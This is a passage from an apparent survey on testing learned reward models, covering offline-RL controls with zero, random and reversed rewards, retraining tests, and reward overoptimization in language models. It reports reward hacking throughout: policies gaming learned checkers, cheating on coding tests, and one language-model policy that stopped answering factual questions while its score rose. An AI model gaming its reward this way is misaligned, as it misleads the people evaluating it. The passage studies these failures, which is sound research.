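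Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so longer recordings are usually better. The robot earns a bonus for every step it stays up, so its average reward is almost certainly positive. The average reward beat the zero reward on all five sets of Hopper recordings and beat the true reward on four of them. Running the average-reward control as well as the zero-reward one therefore keeps an experimenter from underestimating how well a policy can do on Hopper without a task-specific reward.

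### The survival instinct

Imitation doesn't explain all of these results, because policies trained on a wrong reward sometimes do much better than copies of the recordings. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies to find out why. They used a reward of zero, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. These are some of their D4RL scores for an algorithm called ATAC, averaged over ten runs:

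| Recordings | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker-expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

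On Hopper-medium, a policy trained on the reverse of the true reward did better than one trained on the true reward, and far better than one trained to copy the recordings.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of two things, one of which is *pessimism*. An offline algorithm can't try out actions, so most of these algorithms assume that anything missing from the recordings is bad. If rewards can't go below −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the worst possible return is −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. With the settings that Li and colleagues used for ATAC, the estimated value of an action can fall as low as −200. An action missing from the recordings can therefore look worse than earning the lowest reward forever. The policy stays close to the recordings whatever the reward is, and the reward only affects which of the familiar paths it takes.

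The other is a bias in the recordings. Hopper's recordings stop when it falls, after an average of 457 steps in Hopper-medium. To stay close to the recorded states for 1,000 steps, a policy has to keep hopping. ATAC's policy stayed up for an average of 998 steps with the reversed reward, compared with 808 with the true reward. Hopper's true reward includes points for staying up as well as for speed, so the policy also got a high score.

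Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise return under the given reward, without leaving the recorded states and actions

If every policy that stays within the recordings is nearly optimal, the algorithm will find a nearly optimal policy even with a wrong reward. Expert recordings meet this condition because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert.

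The effect is weaker on recordings that show many kinds of behaviour. Hopper-medium-replay comes from several policies, so a policy can stay within the recordings in many ways, and the reward is needed to distinguish the good ones. HalfCheetah never falls and all its recordings last 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. The wrong rewards did about as well as copying on HalfCheetah-medium and much worse on HalfCheetah-medium-expert, where a policy can run badly and still stay within the recordings.

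How much the score depends on the reward also varies with the algorithm. CQL's score on recordings of a half-trained walker fell from 81.4 to 2.0 when the reward was set to zero. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from the return the user requests, scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on Hopper-medium with all four rewards, so a good score from that method on those recordings gives almost no information about the reward.

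When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they removed the moment of falling from the Hopper and Walker recordings, because otherwise falling would count as familiar. With the same cut and the true reward, ATAC scored 88.1 on Hopper-medium instead of 84.8, so the comparison is closer than the table suggests. The researchers also tuned the algorithms separately for each reward and picked the settings with the best true score, so even the zero-reward policies benefited from the true reward. This makes the control stricter, because the zero reward is harder to beat.

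The same effect can occur with robot arms. Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts at each of 15 Meta-World tasks, ending each attempt when it succeeded. On the door-opening task, ATAC succeeded every time with the true reward and with every reward set to zero, and 95 per cent of the time with the reversed reward. In the original version of Meta-World, successful attempts last as long as failed ones, and they note that its recordings generally don't have this bias.

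### Measuring the bias in the recordings

Li and colleagues also propose a measure of how far the recordings alone lead to good behaviour:

data bias = J\* / max(J\* − J_worst, 0)

J\* is an estimate of the best possible true return, and J_worst is the lowest true return among the policies trained on zero, random and reversed rewards. If J\* is 100, ATAC's results give a bias of 100 / (100 − 91.5) = 11.8 for Hopper-medium and 100 / (100 − 48.1) = 1.9 for Hopper-medium-replay. For Walker-expert the denominator is zero, so the bias is infinite.

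Data bias and the degradation formula can lead to different conclusions. HalfCheetah-medium has a data bias of only 100 / (100 − 41.4) = 1.7, because policies trained on wrong rewards perform far worse than the best possible runner. But so does the policy trained on the true reward, and a preference learner should be compared with that policy. The degradation formula makes this comparison, so it better shows whether a set of recordings can test a learned reward. Data bias is more useful for someone who has no reliable reward and wants to know how much harm a bad one could do.

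The degradation depends on the training algorithm as well as the recordings. On HalfCheetah-medium, replacing the true reward with zeros gives a degradation of 16 per cent with ATAC ((51.2 − 43.1) / 51.2) and 24 per cent with CQL ((57.2 − 43.2) / 57.2), compared with Shin and colleagues' 2.5 per cent with AWR. The same recordings would therefore pass their 20 per cent threshold with CQL and fail it with the other two. An experimenter has to run the control with the algorithm that will train on the learned reward, rather than take the result from an older paper.

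### Reading preference-learning scores with the control in mind

Luu and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 108.1 for a two-legged walker, but that score alone doesn't show that the reward model learned anything. In Li and colleagues' experiments, walker policies scored above 100 only when the recordings included expert episodes, so the 108.1 almost certainly comes from recordings of this kind. On such recordings, with a reward of zero, the decision transformer scored at least 108.4 and another algorithm, IQL, scored at least 106.2. Behavioural cloning scored at least 103.0, well above the 90.8 that Luu and colleagues got with human answers. The two papers used different set-ups, so this comparison is rough. A zero-reward run in Luu and colleagues' set-up would test whether their score depends on the learned reward.

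The control is also worth running when a method's score doesn't change with the number of preferences, as with An and colleagues' method in *PAWS*. The score of a policy that learned nothing from the preferences wouldn't change either.

In preference learning, the reversed reward is an especially strict control because it is roughly what a reward model would learn if every rater gave the opposite answer. If a policy trained on the reversed reward scores as well as one trained on the learned reward, you can't tell from the experiment whether the raters gave good answers or the opposite ones.

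Another approach is to choose tasks that imitation can't solve. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a pole attached to it, each 200 steps long. From these recordings they trained one policy to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it anticlockwise. The table shows the average number of steps per episode with the desired behaviour:

| Goal | In the recordings | After training |
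|---|---|---|
| Balance | 23 | 111 |
| Spin clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

All three policies learned from the same recordings, so the differences in their behaviour must come from the preferences. This evidence is convincing even without a zero-reward run.

In a small study by Shin and colleagues, six people compared clips from Maze2D-medium, and the best policy trained on their answers had a return of 122.6. Training on the true reward gave 134.6 and setting every reward to zero gave 34.5, so the human answers produced most of the improvement that the true reward did on this task.

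### Training a new policy on the finished reward

An offline reward model is usually finished before the policy starts training, so an offline score shows whether a new policy can learn from it. But pessimism keeps that policy near the recorded data, where the model's errors are likely to be small. In online learning, the policy can go anywhere, and the usual score comes from a policy that trained while the reward model was still changing. Ibarz and colleagues saw new agents fail when trained on frozen reward models in three Atari games.

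McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied such failures on HalfCheetah in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. A simulated teacher with Bradley–Terry noise answered 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how many steps the original policy trained for. A total of 1 million steps meant 20,000 per round, and 8 million meant 160,000. For each budget, they learned ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new policies on each from random starting weights, using the same algorithm.

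A larger budget raised the true return of the original policies but lowered that of the new ones. Someone who looked only at the original policies would choose the largest budget and get the reward models that were worst for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the range of behaviour the comparisons cover. When the original policy trains for a long time between rounds, it soon runs well, so nearly all the clips show good running. In one run with 8 million steps, most clips had high true rewards, while in one with 1 million steps they were spread over the whole range. A new policy starts out flailing and has to learn to run. If the reward model was trained on few comparisons between flailing and slightly better movement, it gives the new policy poor guidance early in training.

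This is a hypothesis, since they didn't vary the coverage of the clips independently of the budget. One could test it by adding comparisons of clumsy clips to the 8-million-step runs and retraining. It would also help to compare learned returns on the frozen model. A lower return for the new policies than for the original would fit this explanation, while a higher one would point to an exploit.

The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach one corner. More training of the original policy did not hurt retraining, and the new policies did slightly better than the originals. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple task, the original policy either finds the best behaviour for the learned reward in each round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. If so, a policy would rarely do well on a reward model that other policies can't use.

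### Why averaging several reward models helps

In a larger grid, McKinney and colleagues did find retraining failures, which they removed by averaging five reward networks instead of using one. The grid has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with either reward model, so their scores would not have revealed the difference.

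The networks sometimes give a high reward to squares they have no data about. Suppose that staying inside earns a learned reward of 2 per step and that a network's errors on 200 outer squares are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be around 2.7, so the best policy for this reward model is to go to that square and stay there. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and the largest error to around 1.2, so staying inside is best again. Averaging does not remove an error that all five networks share, for instance because the raters never saw the relevant behaviour and the networks extrapolate in the same way.

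The test was also unusually strict. McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, instead of training the new policies by trial and error in these grids. The calculation finds an unexplored square with a high learned reward even if a learning agent would probably never get there. Nobody can do this calculation on a task like Walker, so a reward model may pass the retraining test with one algorithm and fail with a stronger one that explores more.

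### Repaired rewards that survived retraining

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward that a person has written and that leads to bad behaviour. In their traffic task, for example, the written reward pays for high average speed, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no one else can join the highway. Their method, PBRR, learns a correction g from preferences:

repaired reward = written reward + g

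In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current repaired reward and has a simulated teacher compare its episodes with those of a fixed comparison policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It then fits g to all the answers so far. The loss adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy. The first keeps g small on pairs the written reward already ranks correctly. On pairs the written reward ranks wrongly, the second keeps g small for the better episode, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. Both penalties weaken as the repair proceeds.

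To test the repaired rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on them to control traffic, set lockdown rules in a pandemic and give insulin to a patient with diabetes. The new policies came close to the best achievable true return in all three tasks. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, training for longer than during the repair gave the same or better results. In the insulin task, much longer training eventually made the policy worse, which looks like overoptimization. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

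These rewards probably held up better than those of McKinney and colleagues because PBRR trains a new policy in every round. If the new policy finds an exploit, its episodes appear in the next set of comparisons, so the repair process includes a series of small retraining tests. The written reward may also give useful guidance for behaviour that no comparison covers.

The evidence is limited, though, because there were only three random seeds and the retraining test may have been easier than training from random weights. During the repair, each new policy in these three tasks started from the comparison policy's weights, and the paper doesn't specify whether the policies in the retraining test did too. If they did, they skipped the clumsy early stage that may have caused the failures on HalfCheetah.

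Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran a control similar to the trivial-reward one. When they replaced the written reward in a small grid world with a randomly initialised neural network, PBRR no longer found a near-optimal policy. Replacing only the comparison policy with a random one hardly changed the results. PBRR's success therefore depends on the information in the written reward as well as on the preferences, but not on having a good comparison policy.

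### When it is fine to throw the reward away

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward model fails the retraining test shouldn't count as learning a reward function, even if the original policy works. In their view, it learns a policy from preferences, with the reward model as a helpful step along the way. They accept that the failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants a policy that does passably well in the environment where it trained, since that person can discard the reward model after training.

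Suppose an original Walker policy has a true return of 900, but new policies trained on its final reward model average 300. The 900 is reliable for someone who will use that policy unchanged on the same robot. Anyone who trains a new policy on the reward model, whether with a larger network, a better algorithm or a robot of their own, should expect something closer to 300. This may also apply if the original robot later gets heavier legs and its policy needs more training, since the policy will then move in ways that the comparisons never covered. Even ranking other policies by their learned return is risky with such a model, because it may give a high score to behaviour that the original policy never showed.

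The objection also assumes that someone has checked the policy without using the learned reward. On a benchmark, the true return provides that check. On a task with no written reward, people have to watch the policy or apply a test of success before they can safely discard the reward model.

A poor reward model can also pass the retraining test if the task needs little reward information. For example, if a walking task ends each episode when the walker falls, even a nearly worthless reward model might seem to train new policies well. Training some of the new policies on a constant reward instead of the frozen reward model would reveal this.

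## How is the comparison made for language models, which have no true reward to train on?

Nobody has written a function that scores how good a chatbot's answer is, so a language model trained on preferences has no true return and no reference policy to compare it with. People could judge the answers, but plotting a whole training run would take a very large number of judgments, because the differences between neighbouring points are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but researchers were still using the design in 2026.

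### A reward model in place of people

A *gold reward model* stands in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters that came from the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

A starting policy, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, generated pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one was labelled as preferred. The researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons, holding back a tenth for testing, to train smaller reward models, called *proxies*, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

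The gold model therefore acts as both the simulated teacher and the true reward. Each episode is a single answer, so the return is one score. The proxy is deliberately smaller than the gold model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which reuses the design, explains that a small model imitating a powerful one simulates the real problem, in which a reward model has to imitate people.

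The design compares the proxy and gold scores of the same policy. This shows when the proxy stops being a good guide to the gold score, but not how well a policy trained directly on the gold score would have done. One could train such a policy as a reference, since the gold model can score any answer, but the curves of Gao and colleagues don't include one.

### Measuring distance from the starting policy

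Gao and colleagues plot both scores against how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y written by π

Here π(y) is the probability that the optimised policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the optimised policy gives them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The KL is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. For small changes in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues use its square root, d = √KL, which behaves more like a distance.

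They optimised against the proxy with reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the policy, and with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers to each prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer chosen from 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The answer chosen from 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

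Best-of-n has a KL that anyone can calculate without running a model. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. A single random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n has probability density n × u^(n−1). The KL is the average of the logarithm of that density. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n, this gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

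For n = 1,000, the KL is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, so d is 2.43. For n = 60,000, the KL is 10.0 nats and d is 3.16, so sixty times as many samples add only about 4 nats. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. A policy that always gave the same answer would have a KL of zero for any n, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the formula as an upper limit.

### Putting both scores on one scale

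Like other learned rewards, gold and proxy scores have no common zero or unit. Gao and colleagues subtract a constant from each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and divide the gold scores by their standard deviation. If the starting policy's raw gold scores average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.6, a raw score of 4.8 becomes 1.

The proxy needs a different correction because its training labels contain no noise, which makes it overconfident. Gao and colleagues convert gold scores into preference probabilities, then multiply each proxy's scores by the constant that makes them best predict those probabilities. They do this after the experiment, so it can't change which of n answers is selected.

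These choices affect the gap between the two curves but not the distance at which the gold curve peaks, because stretching a curve vertically doesn't move its peak sideways.

### Where the gold score peaks

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

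RL: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast the score improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later.

At the peak, the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For RL, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b × exp(a/b − 1).

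If a = 0.6 and b = 0.12 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching that peak takes choosing from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from 60,000 would lower the score to 0.70. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for RL, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats.

The RL peak is very sensitive to b. If b is 0.18 instead of 0.20, the peak moves from 20 to 35 nats and its height rises from 0.90 to 1.07. A small error in fitting the early part of a run can therefore cause a large error in choosing when to stop.

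Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The RL formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives with a finite slope fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and in the RL runs the same value of a could be used for all proxy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL.

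Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score would add 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points of gold score on average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

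Fresh comparisons should delay the fall in gold score, as they did in the Atari experiments. If training to distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, the formula predicts an extra gold score of b × d × log k. In the RL example, two rounds would add 0.2 × 4.5 × 0.69 = 0.62. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

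### What KL doesn't measure

In the two examples, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 6 nats and RL at 20. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the gap doesn't mean that RL optimised the proxy three times as much. They warn against comparing methods by KL.

A policy's KL from the starting policy can increase through changes that don't affect quality. If the starting policy opens one answer in a thousand with a particular greeting, a policy that always uses the greeting but is otherwise unchanged has a KL of log 1000 = 6.9 nats. That is more than the KL from choosing the best of 1,000 answers, yet the answers are no better. Real policies do something similar. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line at the training step where its gold rating was highest.

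The curves can also be plotted against the proxy score. The curves for the two methods then look much more alike, although RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reaches a higher peak gold score.

KL also appears in the usual RLHF training objective, which Liu and colleagues give as the learned reward minus τ × KL, where τ sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues set τ to zero in most runs. When they varied it, the gold score at a given KL stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, so anyone watching only the proxy would have concluded that the penalty improved the policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

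Wang and colleagues trained with a penalty, and their gold scores levelled off instead of falling. They express both scores in standard deviations of a common set of answers and calculate the share of the proxy gain that the gold score doesn't support:

unsupported share = 1 − gold gain / proxy gain

If the proxy score rises by 1.0 and the gold score by 0.6, the unsupported share of the proxy gain is 0.4. After 600 training steps, this share was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the policy and the proxy. In one run, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end, and after the gold score levelled off, nearly all the proxy gain was unsupported. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell from its peak by only 0.067 standard deviations.

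### Fits without a reward model, and with a data budget

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting policy. Evaluators can still plot quality against KL, but they have no proxy score to plot.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, made the comparison for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell for all three methods, though the largest model showed little or no fall with IPO. Some runs peaked after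 a quarter of the training data.

The RL formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d (√KL), the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The fits therefore support using √KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which formula is right.

The effect of the amount of preference data took longer to pin down. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance and that more data helped after that, but they found no clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, derives one. In a simplified model where the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

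σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With p = 0.5 for simplicity, 600 comparisons give a data term of 6.4 and a limit of 3.6σ, which a KL budget above 6.4 nats can't raise. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the data term is 12.6 and the limit is 5.0σ, only 40 per cent higher.

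The paper tests the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explains 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in log M explains 99.0 per cent, which is too close to √(log M) to tell the two apart. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) predicts significantly better. The slow growth also held when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels.

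The experiments select or reweight answers that the starting policy has already generated, without training a policy. The gold model provides the comparisons. The paper leaves tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Can a gold model stand in for people?

In the riddle example, best-of-n with 30,000 samples chose an answer that described a pothole as a weakness that lets water into a road. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so choosing it counts as an improvement if the gold model is the truth by definition.

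Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that its curves measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They add that reward models may make correlated mistakes. If the gold model and the proxy both score a confident tone too highly, both scores rise as the policy's tone becomes more confident, and the plot shows steady progress. The gold curve would then peak later than a curve of human judgments, or not at all.

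Agreement with human labels gives a rough idea of how accurate a gold model is. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matches 75.2 per cent of held-out human preferences. The gold model in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* matches 79 per cent of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit stories. People also disagree with each other, so not every mismatch is an error. But both figures were measured on answers that existed before optimisation, and the gold model's accuracy matters most on the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

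*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares policies trained with two kinds of reward model, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The gold model usually gives higher scores to policies trained with the kind that doesn't reason. A larger judge from the same model family preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, so this check on optimised answers was inconclusive. The gold model also answers without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the reward models that do the same. The paper suggests testing this by comparing the gold model with its version before fine-tuning, on stories from early and late in training.

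Wang and colleagues average two gold models from different families, which agree on 91.4 per cent of pairs. Judge models from other families agree with the average on 85 to 87 per cent. This makes it less likely that the results reflect one model's quirks, but all of these judges are language models and could share a weakness.

Even a good gold model can miss a failure if the prompts don't bring it out. Wang and colleagues separately asked their policies factual questions and questions about things that don't exist:

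| Policy | Correct answers | No answer | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before RL | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, before RL | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The last policy almost stopped answering factual questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. But its average gold score on the ordinary evaluation prompts rose, by about a third as much as its proxy score. The gold models scored answers that accepted a user's wrong suggestion well below answers that didn't, so their scores were sensitive to factual errors. The average didn't reveal the problem because few of the ordinary prompts tested for it.

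Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, replace the gold model with people. They use collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people have rated. In most of the tests, one person's ratings serve as the proxy and the average of the others' as the truth. Optimisation consists of giving more weight to items with high proxy scores. For small KL, they prove that

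gain in human rating ≈ A d + B d²

This is the best-of-n formula with a = A and b = −B. (Choi and colleagues use d for KL itself, so their version looks different.) The derivation also shows that A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, A is 0.71.

Choi and colleagues estimated the constants A and B from 30 per cent of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. This is good evidence that the formula's shape also holds for human ratings, but only for very gentle optimisation. They tested up to a KL of 0.10, while just choosing the better of two answers can reach 0.19. It is still unknown whether human ratings peak where a gold model's scores do.

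### Tasks with answers that a program can check

Some language tasks do have something close to a true reward. A program can check a model's answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or run its code against a set of tests. Much of the recent progress in reasoning models comes from training on such checks, which researchers call *verifiable rewards*. On these tasks, researchers can train one policy on the check and another on a learned reward, then compare the two.

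Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, made this comparison for maths. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a program that checks answers by fixed rules. In other runs, a language model reviewed every answer the rules had rejected and could still accept it. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems at the best point of each run:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
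|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 41.0% |
| Rules | 55.0% |
| Rules and an off-the-shelf model | 57.3% |
| Rules and a model fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6% |

The anchored score of the off-the-shelf combination is (57.3 − 41.0) / (55.0 − 41.0) = 1.16, with the starting model in place of a random policy. The score can exceed 1 because the rules are not the true reward either. They rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, often because of their format, as with "180 minutes" where the known answer was "3 hours".

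The fine-tuned checker was more accurate than the off-the-shelf one on a fixed set of answers, but it made a worse reward. After about 450 training iterations, its reward diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, which served as the oracle, because the policy had learned to write answers that the checker wrongly accepted. The table uses the best point of each run, so it understates the harm from training past that point. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) finds a similar weakness in an artificial sequence task, where a trained checker was inaccurate on the outputs of the policy trained on its reward.

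The learned reward can also come out ahead when the check does the scoring. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained models to operate a computer on tasks from OSWorld, where a script checks whether each task was done. They trained some policies on the scripts and others on reward models that read the screenshots. The scripts scored them all on tasks they hadn't trained on:

| Training reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
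|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

Policies trained with SeekJudge beat those trained on scripts by 3.3 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1.15. This result is more convincing because the scoring should favour the policies trained on scripts. Those policies did best on the training tasks, but with only 12 to 24 training tasks in each group, they may have learned the particular tasks instead of a general skill.

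SeekJudge also gives partial credit and scores individual steps, so the policies differ in how much reward information they received as well as in its source. In one group of tasks, Wan and colleagues reduced SeekJudge to a yes-or-no verdict like the scripts'. The policy trained with SeekJudge still led by 35.9 to 30.4 per cent, so partial credit probably isn't the whole explanation. Errors in the scripts may also contribute to the lead. In a separate test, people re-examined 71 attempts on which scripts and a different model-based judge disagreed, and they agreed with the judge more often.

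Researchers can avoid doubts about the check by building a task where they know the correct reward and deliberately spoiling the one used for training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a coding task where the policy can earn the training reward by cheating. A reference policy trains on the gold reward, which runs the code against the original tests. Adding a second, learned reward for resembling human demonstrations brought accuracy close to the reference policy's, with very little cheating, even though a tenth of the demonstrations cheated. The learned reward alone also led to little cheating but barely improved accuracy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) spoils the training reward in seven ways, each affecting one stage of its calculation, while an exact check scores both the reasoning and the outcome of every attempt.

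For open-ended questions, the nearest equivalent is to train one policy on a weak judge and another on a strong judge, then score both with a judge better than either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of judges as the better judge and looks at the criteria that a policy has just learned to satisfy, according to the judge it trains on. On medical questions, the panel found that the policy trained on the weak judge didn't meet about 39 per cent of these criteria early in training and about 64 per cent by the end. Training on the strong judge, which agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

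Checkable tasks can also reveal problems with a learned reward for ordinary conversation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training a reasoning model on a reward model for helpfulness could raise the reward model's score while performance on complex reasoning tasks fell. The fall shows that training did some harm. Steady reasoning scores would be weaker evidence that training had worked, because they don't measure whether the answers in conversation have become more helpful.

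## Can a reward model be judged without training a policy on it?

Testing a reward model by training a policy on it takes a lot of time and compute, and a poor result may be due to the training algorithm instead of the reward model. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on it correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred option. The original test would not have revealed this mistake.

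Researchers would like to check the reward model itself, by comparing its outputs with the true reward or with people's choices. But a reward model can pass such a check and still produce a bad policy.

### Ranking 99 per cent of pairs correctly

The usual check is preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred item the higher score. It needs only labelled pairs, so it also works on tasks without a true reward.

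Suppose a robot clears crumbs from a table. Ordinary clips have true rewards between 1 and 10, depending on how clean the table gets, and the reward model scores them perfectly. In one clip out of 200, the robot sweeps the crumbs under a mat. The true reward for this is 0, but the reward model gives it 12 because the table looks spotless. A random pair contains exactly one such clip with probability 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 1 per cent. The reward model gets those pairs wrong and almost all the others right, so its preference accuracy is about 99 per cent.

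A policy that maximises this learned reward hides the crumbs every time. It earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 10. The difference is its *regret*, the true return lost by not following the best policy. If the robot hid crumbs in only one clip in 20,000, the accuracy would be 99.99 per cent and the regret would still be 10. A test of 1,000 pairs would have about a one in ten chance of including the mistake.

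Low accuracy can also be harmless. A reward model that gives the cleanest table the highest score and scores everything else at random ranks only about half of all pairs correctly, yet the policy that maximizes its score has no regret.

### What the data have to cover

The regret has two sources. Write J for true return and Ĵ for learned return, π\* for the policy with the highest true return and π̂ for the policy with the highest learned return. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(π\*),

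J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

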